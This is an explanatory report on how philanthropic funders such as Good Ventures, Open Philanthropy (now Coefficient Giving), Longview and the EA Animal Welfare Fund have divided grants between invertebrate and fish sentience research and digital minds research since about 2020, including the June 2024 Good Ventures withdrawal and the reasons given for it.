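# How philanthropic funders have divided money between animal sentience research and digital minds research since 2020

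## The funders, the fields and the way grants are chosen

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Hardly anyone doubts that humans, dogs and pigs are sentient, but fish, shrimp, insects and AI systems are harder cases. A small group of private funders pays for most of the research on whether these animals and AI systems can suffer and what would follow if they can. Since about 2020, these funders have divided their money between two young fields. One studies animals that few charities have ever worked on, including invertebrates, chiefly shrimp, crabs and insects. The other studies digital minds, which are AI or other computer-based systems that might be conscious or might be moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake).

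A donor may have to choose between projects in the two fields that cost about the same. In March 2025 the EA Animal Welfare Fund gave $117,000 to a group to test whether ice slurry, properly used, stuns shrimp and spares them pain at slaughter. According to EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund*, the test was to take place on a working farm in a hot climate rather than in a laboratory, where conditions are easier to control. A similar sum could pay a neuroscientist or a computer scientist to spend a year studying whether things can go well or badly for a language model. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, offered research fellows $55,000 to $150,000 a year for work of that kind.

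Few donors fund either animal sentience research or digital minds research. When EA Funds backed shrimp work in spring 2022, it noted that no other animal welfare group focused explicitly on shrimp. Longview's announcement of its 2025 funding round, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, put the number of people working full-time on digital sentience at a few dozen.

### Who pays, who advises and who does the work

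The largest donor by far is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna, reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. The foundation has no staff and relies on outside advice, mainly from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In 2023, Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation.

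Coefficient Giving's staff look for grant opportunities, investigate them and write recommendations. The money then comes from Good Ventures, a public charity, a social welfare organisation (a separate class of nonprofit in US tax law) or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders advise on where the money goes), according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Coefficient Giving asks its grantees not to call it a foundation, which is reasonable because much of the money people attribute to it belongs to someone else.

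According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, over 99% of the grants that staff recommend are approved. This figure doesn't show how much influence the donors have, because it covers only grants that reached the recommendation stage, and staff have little reason to write up a grant in an area the donors have ruled out. Open Philanthropy at one time planned to have staff estimate how to split the money between broad areas, but left the final decision on Good Ventures' capital to its funders. They used that power in June 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several sub-causes (strands of work within a larger programme). Good Ventures described the decision as its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. Tuna chairs Good Ventures' board and both of Coefficient's main boards, and Moskovitz sits on all three.

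Coefficient has other donors too, who supplied over $200 million in 2025. Since the change of name its programmes have become funds that an outside donor can support one at a time. As *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff post on the EA Forum, acknowledged, the resulting split between funds may differ from the one that Coefficient itself would think best. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, or EA, a movement of people who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Most of the organisations here have some tie to it.)

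The Navigation Fund is a private foundation that began in November 2023 with money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund*. It first aimed to give $20 million a year and now gives over $60 million. Farm animal welfare is one of the three cause areas listed in The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*. Digital minds are not on that list because the fund handed that work to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also founded. The handover came after the fund co-sponsored the 2025 fellowships on AI sentience, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

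Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly directs other people's money. It advises donors who give over $1 million a year and also runs its own funds. Its main concerns are advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats (Longview Philanthropy, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*). In this small field, it has become the main organiser of open calls for work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of Longview (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

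Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that has existed since 2019 and was formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments. Its remit covers animal welfare and AI welfare (research and practical work on whether AI systems have interests, and how to treat them if they do). Macroscopic is one of the few funders of AI welfare research, and it also invested in two early funding rounds of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has therefore had a financial interest in a company whose products that research examines.

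The EA Animal Welfare Fund works on a smaller scale. It pools donations from many people, and a handful of managers choose the grants. Most grants support work on farmed animals, though the fund's scope also includes invertebrates and wild animals. EA Funds, its parent body, says the fund was largely responsible for starting shrimp welfare as a field, because it paid for the research that identified the problem and then for the launch of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with producers.

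The research behind that decision came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with teams on animal welfare, global health and comparing causes. Its staff have worked on sentience in both invertebrates and AI systems. Eleos AI is a much younger research group that works only on AI welfare. In 2025 it carried out an outside welfare assessment of an Anthropic model, as The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* reported. Wild Animal Initiative is trying to establish wild animal welfare as an academic discipline. It does research and makes grants to scientists. The Arthropoda Foundation is a small grantmaker for the science of insect and other arthropod welfare. It is also a grantee, because it has to raise the money it gives away.

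### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving choose causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Tractability is how much progress money can produce on it. Neglectedness is how little money and labour it already receives relative to its size. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the standard illustration of neglectedness. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly a hundred times as much research money, so research spending per death is about twelve times as high for cancer.

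That ratio matters because a donor controls only where the next dollar goes. Suppose a field has ten worthwhile projects and no money. The first gift, if the donor chooses well, pays for the best project. Once nine have funding, a gift of the same size pays for the tenth best. The field's record, which reflects the average dollar already spent, may then be excellent and still overstate what a new gift would achieve. The three criteria are proxies for how much good an extra dollar would do, and a formula combines them to estimate this.

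This reasoning has limits. Some problems are neglected because they are hard, as Tuna pointed out to Stanford PACS, and the first grants in a field may achieve very little if nobody there is competent to use them. Coefficient also funds crowded fields when the problem is big enough, and over the last decade it has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found difficult to forecast.

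Coefficient Giving has used two definitions of neglectedness. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, it counts attention from donors, businesses and governments, but in its 2025 announcement it counted only philanthropic resources. The difference matters a good deal for digital minds because Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to work on AI welfare, and their salaries make the field less neglected only under the broader definition. Aquaculture raises the same problem, because companies and governments pay for research on fish health that sometimes bears on fish welfare.

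Other funders ask similar questions, though not always using the three words. The EA Animal Welfare Fund estimates the likelihood of success and what would happen without its grant. Longview required fellowship applicants to explain what they would do without the fellowship.

Funders judging the importance of work on fish, shrimp, insects or AI systems face an uncertainty that malaria and lead poisoning don't raise, which is whether those they hope to help can feel anything. People can report their pain, and other mammals are enough like us in brain and behaviour that it seems safe to infer they feel it too. A shrimp has nerves and reacts to injury, but its nervous system is so different from ours that it might react without feeling anything. A language model can describe distress fluently, but it learned to do so from human text, so its descriptions are weak evidence that it feels anything.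 Longview Philanthropy says no reliable method exists for telling whether an AI system is sentient. The philosopher Ned Block, whose argument The Digital Minds Newsletter summarised, sees a tension between the theories of consciousness on which AI systems could be conscious and those on which simple animals could be. A donor who leaned towards one family of theories would then have a reason, apart from cost, to favour one field over the other.

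### Four kinds of spending

Phrases such as "money for AI sentience" or "money for shrimp" usually cover activities with different aims. Sentience research is the study of whether a kind of being can feel at all. For AI systems, Longview's suggested topics include computational correlates of consciousness (features of a program that would accompany experience) and tests of whether a model can reliably report its own internal states.

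Welfare research assumes that a being can feel, or at least that this is likely enough, and investigates what makes its life better or worse. The ice slurry study, for example, could show which slaughter method is preferable if shrimp are sentient, but not whether they are. Such research is scarcer for AI. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) described valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, as especially neglected compared with the question of whether AI systems are conscious.

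Practical and advocacy work tries to change how people treat these beings now. In the second half of 2025, the EA Animal Welfare Fund approved $137,000 for Crustacean Compassion, a British group that campaigns for legal protection of crabs, lobsters and prawns. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* credits the group with getting these animals included in the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The nearest AI equivalent is Anthropic's decision to let some models end a conversation, though the company was changing its own products and needed no grant.

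Field-building brings people and institutions into a field, through fellowships, conferences and mentorship schemes, for example. Much of Wild Animal Initiative's work is field-building. Longview considers the small number of people working on digital minds to be the main bottleneck, and it put field-building first among the areas of interest in its 2026 call.

A single grant often does several of these things. The slurry study is welfare research, but its results are also supposed to inform global certification standards. Longview's call covered research, governance, welfare interventions and career changes. Comparing the whole of such a call with the budget for experiments on shrimp pain would mean comparing a whole field with one part of another, and some of the apparent differences between animal and AI funding come from this mistake.

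### Gaps in the grant records

Any estimate of total funding has to rely on public grant lists, which have gaps that affect the two fields unequally.

Timing is the simplest problem. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended £781,499 (about $905,000 at the time) for two years of fish welfare research at the University of Stirling. Longterm Wiki's *University of Stirling — Fish Welfare Research (2022)* lists the whole sum under September 2022, so a chart of spending by year would show a spike followed by nothing, even though the researchers were at work throughout. Funders may also take time to pay out the grants they approve. In the second half of 2025 the EA Animal Welfare Fund approved about $2.48 million and paid out $0.94 million, so the total for that half-year is more than two and a half times as large if approvals are counted instead of payments.

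Some gifts are made public late or never. Coefficient now posts basic information about all grants by default, but under the process described in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff considered case by case whether to publish, and a backlog or a grantee's request could delay the page. EA Funds left a $42,000 grant out of its report for March and April 2022 at the applicant's request, and listed another, of $185,000, without the recipient's name. The Animal Welfare Fund covered 23 months of grants in a single report, *May 2022 to March 2024*, in which Linch explained that the fund had deliberately put evaluation ahead of public reporting. When Longview advises a donor who then pays the grantee directly, the gift may not appear in any of Longview's lists. American tax returns eventually fill some of these gaps, but they take between six months and two years after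 filing to reach the nonprofit data service Candid, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. The fewest returns are therefore available for 2025 and 2026, when digital minds funding was growing.

Regranting, by contrast, can inflate the totals. If a foundation gives to the Arthropoda Foundation, which then pays an entomologist, both grants may appear in public lists, and adding them together would count the same dollars twice.

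A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's database listed each grant under a single focus area, which did not always match the grant's purpose. For example, a $1.5 million grant to Rethink Priorities for its global health team was listed under "Effective Giving & Careers". The database also gave no amount for a grant to the University of Texas at Austin. Grants for farmed fish and shrimp are comparatively easy to find because farm animal welfare has long been a programme with its own label. Digital minds had no such label among Good Ventures' major focus areas. A grant for research on AI consciousness could be filed under AI risk or capacity building for global catastrophic risks, or be an unmarked part of general support for an organisation with many other activities, so a search by programme would miss it.

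## First grants for animal sentience and AI consciousness, 2020 to mid-2024

Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* contains both Open Philanthropy's early case for spending money on fish and one of its early estimates of whether a computer program might be conscious. Muehlhauser, a staff researcher who stressed that he was no specialist, asked which beings are moral patients. He considered only whether they are conscious, and left moral weight, or how much one being's welfare counts against another's, for later.

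Because no theory of consciousness satisfied him, he relied on four rough signs: how recently a species shared an ancestor with humans, how closely its brain resembles ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems and how many neurons it has. He had no formula for combining them, so he guessed at probabilities, worked out afterwards which signs had influenced him, and adjusted some of the guesses. He gave two probabilities for each being because he suspected that the kind of consciousness he cared about morally was slightly broader than the kind he had defined from human examples.

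| Being | Probability of consciousness, defined from human examples | Probability of consciousness of a kind he cared about morally |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 85% | 90% |
| Chicken | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit fly | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo | under 5% | under 5% |

AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Muehlhauser could trace most of what it did and saw nothing that looked like consciousness. He still gave it a nonzero probability of being conscious, because many scholars hold views that seem to imply it was. He called his probabilities "made-up" and was unsure whether anyone should act on them. His AlphaGo estimate is also a poor guide to later AI systems, since AlphaGo could only play Go.

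Muehlhauser had hoped to find a line in the evolutionary tree, such as the possession of a cortex, below which consciousness became much less likely. He found none, and this was the finding that did affect funding, because it left little reason to treat fish very differently from chickens. People kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap. Open Philanthropy began investigating fish grants months before the report came out. Muehlhauser warned that moral weight might yet undermine the case for these grants, and he had a hunch that crabs and insects, if conscious at all, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals.

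### The first fish grants

In February 2017 the British charity Compassion in World Farming received $854,088 to build a team that would press European food companies on fish welfare, according to Good Ventures' *Compassion in World Farming — Fish Welfare* (2017). Good Ventures' *Dyrevernalliansen — Fish Welfare (2017)* records a two-year grant of $378,000 to a Norwegian group to work with Norwegian fish farmers. Good Ventures also reported that the Albert Schweitzer Foundation received €299,000 (about $317,000) for a welfare standard for German retailers.

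Open Philanthropy recommended about $536,000 for Eurogroup for Animals and explained why in a text that Longterm Wiki (2017) reproduces. It said that fish made up about three quarters of all farmed vertebrates, and that most of them lived longer and in harsher conditions than other farm animals. It concluded that fish farming plausibly caused more suffering than any other kind of farming, yet it knew of no major animal group campaigning on the issue. That either slightly overstated the neglect or used "campaign" narrowly, since Compassion in World Farming was already pressing companies on fish before its grant.

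In June 2017, Open Philanthropy made the largest of these early grants, giving the Humane Slaughter Association $2,528,678 to commission research on farmed fish, crabs and lobsters, or octopus and squid (*Humane Slaughter Association — Fish, Crustacean, and Cephalopod Welfare*, 2017). Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal programme, recommended the grant. Crustaceans were therefore in the portfolio from 2017, though the association could have spent all the money on fish.

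### Research on sentience and on wild animals

All of those grants were based on the premise that it is likely enough that fish can suffer. Research on what animals feel, rather than how to treat them, entered the portfolio more slowly. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $468,004 over two years for Rethink Priorities to study welfare and sentience, especially in poorly understood species. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research* (2022) describes the money as being for helping academic collaborators publish papers and for building a network of animal welfare researchers.

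A larger grant went to Queen Mary University of London for research on animal sentience by Lars Chittka, known for his experiments on bees, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Open Philanthropy listed it as £760,184 (about $981,000) over three years, and Longterm Wiki's *Queen Mary University of London — Animal Sentience Research* dates it to July 2023.

Research on wild animals received considerably more. Good Ventures' *Wild Animal Initiative — Animal Welfare Research* (2021) lists a June 2021 grant to Wild Animal Initiative of $3.5 million over two years. The grant was for academic research in welfare biology, the study of how well or badly animals' lives go. It let the group choose the scientists itself. Until then, the group had suggested single projects to Open Philanthropy, such as a University of Glasgow study of how city life and artificial light affect birds, for which Open Philanthropy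 recommended about $110,000.

Wild Animal Initiative's *Research Fund* (2021), a version of the proposal behind the grant, budgeted about $105,000 per project, the cost of a recent grant that had covered a PhD candidate and some equipment. At that price, $3.5 million would fund 33 projects. By July 2023, the group had paid out a little over $1.3 million across 42 projects, or roughly $31,000 each (Wild Animal Initiative, 2023). The proposal had allowed for smaller projects, and some of the money may have gone to other costs or still been owed to researchers. But after two years, the scientists had received well under half of the $3.5 million, which suggests that a field with few established researchers can't absorb millions of dollars quickly.

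Open Philanthropy increased its support for Wild Animal Initiative, which announced $6 million in July 2023 for its grants programme and general operations and planned to continue the programme for three more years. Open Philanthropy described a follow-up grant of $2.5 million for regrants and fellowships, which may be part of the $6 million.

New York University received $300,000 in August 2022 for workshops and other field-building on wild animal welfare, led by Becca Franks and Jeff Sebo, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2022). The programme's next grant, $200,000 in July 2024, was an "exit grant", according to Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*. It came a month after Good Ventures withdrew from several sub-causes.

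Besides the 2022 Stirling grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $625,000 over two and a half years for The Center for Responsible Seafood to study three commonly farmed fish species and find a better way to judge whether stunning is humane. Good Ventures' *The Center for Responsible Seafood — Fish Welfare Research and Promotion* (2022) dates the grant to April of that year.

Rethink Priorities also received much more for research on which interventions work than for research on poorly understood species. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* (2024) lists $2,883,550 under January 2024 for research on ways to improve farm animal welfare, but describes three grants totalling $3,073,550 over two years, so a total based on the headline figures would miss $190,000.

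### Shrimp, crabs and insects

In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 in general support for the Shrimp Welfare Project, a new charity that the EA Animal Welfare Fund had helped to launch. In November 2023, the charity received $2 million over two years to install stunners at major producers, reduce crowding on South Asian farms and make the industry more aware of shrimp welfare, according to Good Ventures' *Shrimp Welfare Project — General Support (2023)*. Crustacean Compassion, which Open Philanthropy had supported since February 2021, received a two-year grant of £700,000 (about $864,000) in January 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Crustacean Compassion — General Support (2023)*.

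These three grants total about $3.2 million, more than twice what Rethink Priorities and Queen Mary together received for their sentience research. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund practical work on shrimp and crabs before the science was settled.

Insects received much less. Bollard (2021) explained his worries about insect farming in *The Promise and Perils of Insect Farming*. Two French companies had raised $372 million and $165 million within a year, more than the whole sector had raised in all previous years. Rethink Priorities estimated that farms already reared about a trillion insects a year, and a single new cricket farm in Canada could hold 20 to 29 billion live insects at once. There was also some evidence that insects might suffer. In one experiment, flies subjected to unavoidable punishment entered a depression-like state, and lithium, which doctors prescribe for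 depression in people, relieved it.

Bollard thought this proved nothing about suffering, and wrote that he didn't know whether insects can suffer. Even if they can, crowded, damp and dark farms resemble the places where many insects naturally live. He argued for acting early because chicken farming in the 1930s and fish farming in the 1980s had grown almost unopposed until they were too powerful to undo, and because it is easier to oppose deregulation than to win new rules later. But he did not want advocates to abandon proven work on other animals. He had also hesitated to write about insects, because critics have long used insect suffering to make concern for other animals look absurd.

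The grants that followed were modest and indirect. According to Good Ventures, Rethink Priorities received $268,684 for work by Meghan Barrett, a biologist who studies insects, to bring more researchers into animal welfare science. The grant description does not mention insects. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Field-Building* dates the grant to February 2023.

Good Ventures reported a two-year, $120,000 grant to the Stockholm Environment Institute, partly for a report on the environmental impact of insect farming. Longterm Wiki's *Stockholm Environment Institute — Farm Animal Welfare Sustainability Reports* dates the grant to October 2023. The grant fits Bollard's doubts about the environmental benefits of insect farming, which are its main selling point. He doubted them because most farms feed their insects grain or good by-products, then sell the insects as feed for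 fish and chickens. A report that supported his view would weaken the case for insect farming whether or not insects are sentient.

### Two grants for AI consciousness in Montreal

Open Philanthropy made its early grants for AI consciousness in autumn 2021, a few months after the first large grant for wild animals. The Université de Montréal received CAN$266,200 ($210,552) in September, according to Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mila, a Montreal institute for machine learning research, received CAN$295,900 ($237,931) in November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

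Both grants were for "a research project investigating AI consciousness and moral patienthood" and paid for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. The two institutions were to collaborate with each other and with the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, so the grants look like two payments for one project. Together they came to about $448,000, which is close to what Rethink Priorities received a year later for work on poorly understood species and less than half of the Queen Mary grant.

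Muehlhauser, who had compared trout with AlphaGo in 2017, investigated the Mila grant. The titles of both grants mention "Artificial Intelligence" but not consciousness.

### What other funders gave

Polaris Ventures, a foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures, was an early supporter of work on both animal and artificial minds. Its past grants include one to New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, according to the EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic. The programme began in autumn 2022 under Jeff Sebo and studies the consciousness and the moral, legal and political status of animals and AI systems together.

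In May 2024 the programme secured a $6 million endowment, with $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Polaris. This was more than thirteen times the Montreal grants, but the university will spend mainly the returns. At 4% to 5% a year, a common rate for endowments, those would be $240,000 to $300,000. The money is not solely for animal sentience research or solely for digital minds research.

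The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation funded a three-year project, led by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, on whether a computer that matched human abilities would also experience sights, sounds and thoughts. The project aimed to show that computers can be intelligent without being conscious, which would weaken the case for AI welfare work. Some of the money for AI consciousness research therefore comes from people who do not expect to find it.

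The EA Animal Welfare Fund made many small grants. One, described in Linch's report, was $63,000 to Planet For All Hong Kong from September 2022, for one full-time and two part-time staff to start the city's first movement for aquatic animals. Grants of this size could start a group but were too small to fund a university research programme for several years.

### Separate programmes, separate budgets

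Open Philanthropy filed the shrimp, fish, insect and Queen Mary grants under farm animal welfare, and both Montreal grants under potential risks from advanced AI. A 2025 copy of its website lists farm animal welfare in the Global Health & Wellbeing portfolio, with global health and scientific research, and AI risk in the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, with biosecurity.

The wild animal grants were harder to classify. Open Philanthropy said that its farm animal welfare team had recommended the $3.5 million for Wild Animal Initiative, but did not claim that wild animals fell within farm animal welfare. It also made at least one exception by filing an animal welfare grant under longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great weight in present decisions. That grant gave Animal Ethics $6,100 for research on animal welfare in the long-run future.

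Emily Oehlsen, who led the global health and wellbeing grantmaking, explained how the budgets worked in her reply to Ariel Simnegar's *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023). Farm animal welfare and human-centred work each had a separate "bar", a rough level of cost-effectiveness that a grant had to reach. Within each area, staff tried to divide money so that the last dollar did about as much good in one strand as in another, but they did not try to do this between areas. The split between areas, including Open Philanthropy's other grantmaking, came from something closer to worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the one that seems best.

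The Queen Mary proposal therefore had to compete with campaigns against hen cages and efforts to improve fish slaughter. Amanda Hungerford, a programme officer for farm animal welfare whom Simnegar quotes, said the team had to decline projects that could probably do a lot of good.

The Montreal project competed for funding with other AI risk work. Mila had received $2.4 million over four years for technical safety research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), and the two consciousness grants together came to less than a fifth of that. Open Philanthropy gave no reason in either grant description for treating AI consciousness as a matter of AI risk. If its staff had turned the project down, the $448,000 would most likely have stayed in AI risk rather than going to work on animals such as shrimp.

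The fields shared a donor, and someone had to decide how much each portfolio received. They also shared one piece of research. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $315,500 over two years for Rethink Priorities to study moral patienthood and moral weight. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* dates the recommendation to March 2021. Muehlhauser and Bollard investigated the grants jointly. Open Philanthropy hoped the results would help it compare farm animal projects and "prioritize across causes", but it filed the grants under farm animal welfare alone.

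### The 2023 argument for a larger animal share

Simnegar wanted Open Philanthropy to act on that research. By his count, an average of 17% of its annual "neartermist" giving (grants to help people and animals living now or soon) had gone to animals. He proposed raising that share to a majority over several years.

He began from a 2016 calculation by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, which estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, the dollar bought the equivalent of about 100 hen-years, at a cent each. The best charity recommended by the evaluator GiveWell prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. If hens and humans counted equally, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and even if a human counted for 100 times as much as a hen, they did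 100 times as much. Rethink Priorities' moral weights, together with a later analysis of the campaigns, suggested that they did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar.

Simnegar then considered how a donor could reject the conclusion. A donor could hold that pleasure and pain are only a small part of human welfare, but that part would have to be about 0.1% to cancel a factor of 1,000. Or a donor could value a unit of human welfare 1,000 times as highly as the same unit in another animal. A donor could also combine milder versions of the two views, holding that pleasure and pain make up 1% of human welfare and valuing each unit of human welfare ten times as highly. He found all of these implausible, partly because many people in severe pain would accept a substantial risk of death to end it.

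He also thought controversy was no excuse, since Open Philanthropy had given most of its longtermist money to AI risk in 2017, 2019 and 2021 even though thoughtful people disagreed about that too. He cited AI only as a precedent. He wanted to move money from human health and wellbeing, which would not have reduced funding for AI safety or AI consciousness.

Oehlsen replied that Open Philanthropy put the gap in cost-effectiveness between the next animal grant and the next human one within one order of magnitude, rather than three, and that a gap of this size was within the margin of error. The best campaigns had already been funded, so the next one would be about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis that produced the three-order estimate. Open Philanthropy also assumed a narrower range between the best and worst lives an animal can have, and it used its own moral weights,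 which were lower than Rethink Priorities' and drew partly on Muehlhauser's work.

This puzzled some readers, since Open Philanthropy had paid for the weights. Carl Shulman, a researcher speaking for himself, answered that a funder can value research without accepting its conclusions. He also made a technical objection, that the same beliefs can produce very different weights depending on which animal serves as the unit. In a simplified example, there is a 1% chance that an elephant matters a million times as much as a fruit fly, because its brain does so much more, and a 99% chance that they matter equally. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, the elephant's expected value is about 10,000. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, the fly's expected value is about 0.99, which makes the two nearly equal.

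Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had in effect settled its results in advance by using humans as the unit of welfare. The same objection applies to using flies, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer either unit. But the objection does show that a table of moral weights isn't enough to decide how to split funding. Shulman added that very large AI minds might have far more expected welfare than humans, so the choice of unit could matter as much for digital minds as for insects. He still thought a corrected version of the case for small animals had considerable merit.

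Oehlsen left open whether Open Philanthropy should equalise returns between animals and people, and said staff would think more about it in 2024. If they concluded that it should and the gap was large, she expected the allocation to change, but only after programme staff had ample notice. She declined to publish the weights for now because Open Philanthropy was too unsure of them.

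## Good Ventures' withdrawal in June 2024 and its reasons

Oehlsen had expected staff to spend part of 2024 considering how to split funding between animals and people. In June, Good Ventures changed the allocation itself, for other reasons. It announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term, though it still planned to increase its overall giving in its existing areas.

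The sub-causes Good Ventures was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It gave about $579 million in 2023, so at that level all the sub-causes together, including those unrelated to animals, would have received less than about $29 million a year. The withdrawal was still a large change for wild animal research, where $2 million a year was half the main organisation's budget.

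The foundation said its leaders were short of time. It had added many areas within a couple of years to give its money away faster, and each one took "significant time and energy". It now wanted fewer strategies "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It admitted that it was very likely passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

Good Ventures also told grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and nothing in the announcement suggests that the work was poor. If the leaders were keeping the areas they believed in more, they presumably believed less in the ones they dropped. They could still have valued that work, since a donor can expect a grant to do good without being sure enough to take public responsibility for it.

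Berger, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, confirmed that the foundation had not asked his staff to weigh the costs and benefits. He apologised to grantees for the surprise and said that staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to take up the donors' attention. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, predicted that staff would report a huge shift and say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but said that "huge" was a judgment call.

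### The fields that lost their funder

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes. Months later, a forum user was still trying to piece one together by asking grantees in a thread titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The fullest early list came from an EA Forum commenter, who named wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare including farmed shrimp, digital minds and, with some doubt, gene editing.

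The evidence of withdrawal is strongest for wild animal work. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund such work, and Good Ventures describes the July 2024 payment to New York University's wild animal programme on its grant page as an exit grant.

Organisations that lost money confirmed the withdrawal from invertebrate work. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that Good Ventures had decided to stop making grants for farmed invertebrates, and both the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Arthropoda Foundation described losing Open Philanthropy's support. The commenter's list did not include farmed fish, which are vertebrates.

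Unlike the animal groups, which lost existing funding, digital minds researchers lost funding they might have received. Berger gave digital minds as an example of a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. There was no existing programme to leave. Open Philanthropy had recommended the two Montreal grants in 2021, but as AI risk grants, and they did not commit it to a field. In October 2025, Good Ventures reversed its decision not to enter the area.

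The missing list made it harder for other donors to step in. Berger invited anyone interested in digital minds to get in touch, but he did not mention shrimp or wild animals, and one reader asked how a donor who cared about those would learn of the gap. Moskovitz replied to a similar complaint that he was "not detailing specific decisions" because people used extra information as "additional attack surface area". He later said he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue over every boundary. Some grantees may also have preferred not to be named. Wild Animal Initiative understood that at least one affected charity thought being named was risky, even as a recipient of replacement money.

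### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length on the forum. He later deleted his account, and the forum then listed his comments as anonymous, though copies of his profile still show several of them. He became frustrated that readers kept reducing his reasons to a fear of bad publicity, and he asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

He felt limits on "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". While the foundation was expanding, its money had seemed almost infinite, and he had assumed that everything else was too. He spent some energy on nearly every cause, and begrudged it more where he lacked conviction. He also feared retribution for his political giving, but he put up with that stress because he believed in the work. The areas he cut lay "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential".

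Moskovitz gave insects as his example of low conviction, worrying about "the opportunity cost of funding insect welfare instead of chicken, cow, or pig welfare". He thought he could be convinced, but he had considered the question for a long time and had not been convinced yet. He did not explain whether he doubted that insects can feel, that they matter much if they do, or that anyone knows how to help them, and he cited no estimates like those of Muehlhauser or Rethink Priorities. He said that the sums were small but kept growing, and that the farm animal programme kept adding small areas of this kind.

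That complaint makes sense if attention is the scarce resource. Suppose each sub-cause takes 20 hours of the founders' time a year, regardless of size. A field that can absorb $2 million then takes ten hours per million dollars, while one that can absorb $100 million takes twelve minutes per million. Neglected fields tend to be small because they have few organisations to fund. Neglect is a reason to give by the usual test, but a field's small size counts against it when the donor's time is the constraint. Coefficient Giving's three criteria don't include how much of the donor's time a field would require.

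Good Ventures had relied on Open Philanthropy partly to spare its founders the work of investigating grants, so one commenter asked why they couldn't delegate the worry too. Moskovitz replied that responsibility doesn't transfer so easily. He had proposed giving a lump sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but his team had told him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019, Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, although he hadn't voted for Boudin, and a public clarification helped only a little.

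He also no longer trusted his advisers enough to stop checking their grants, writing that he had disagreed with the results of too many and that "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either". The foundation had first tried to remove individual grants, but he could not predict well enough, when a grant was made, whether he would regret it. He therefore cut whole categories, knowing that some good work would lose funding. Much of his dissatisfaction concerned the rationalist community around LessWrong, some of whose guests and speakers he found objectionable. He made no similar complaint about shrimp researchers or philosophers of mind.

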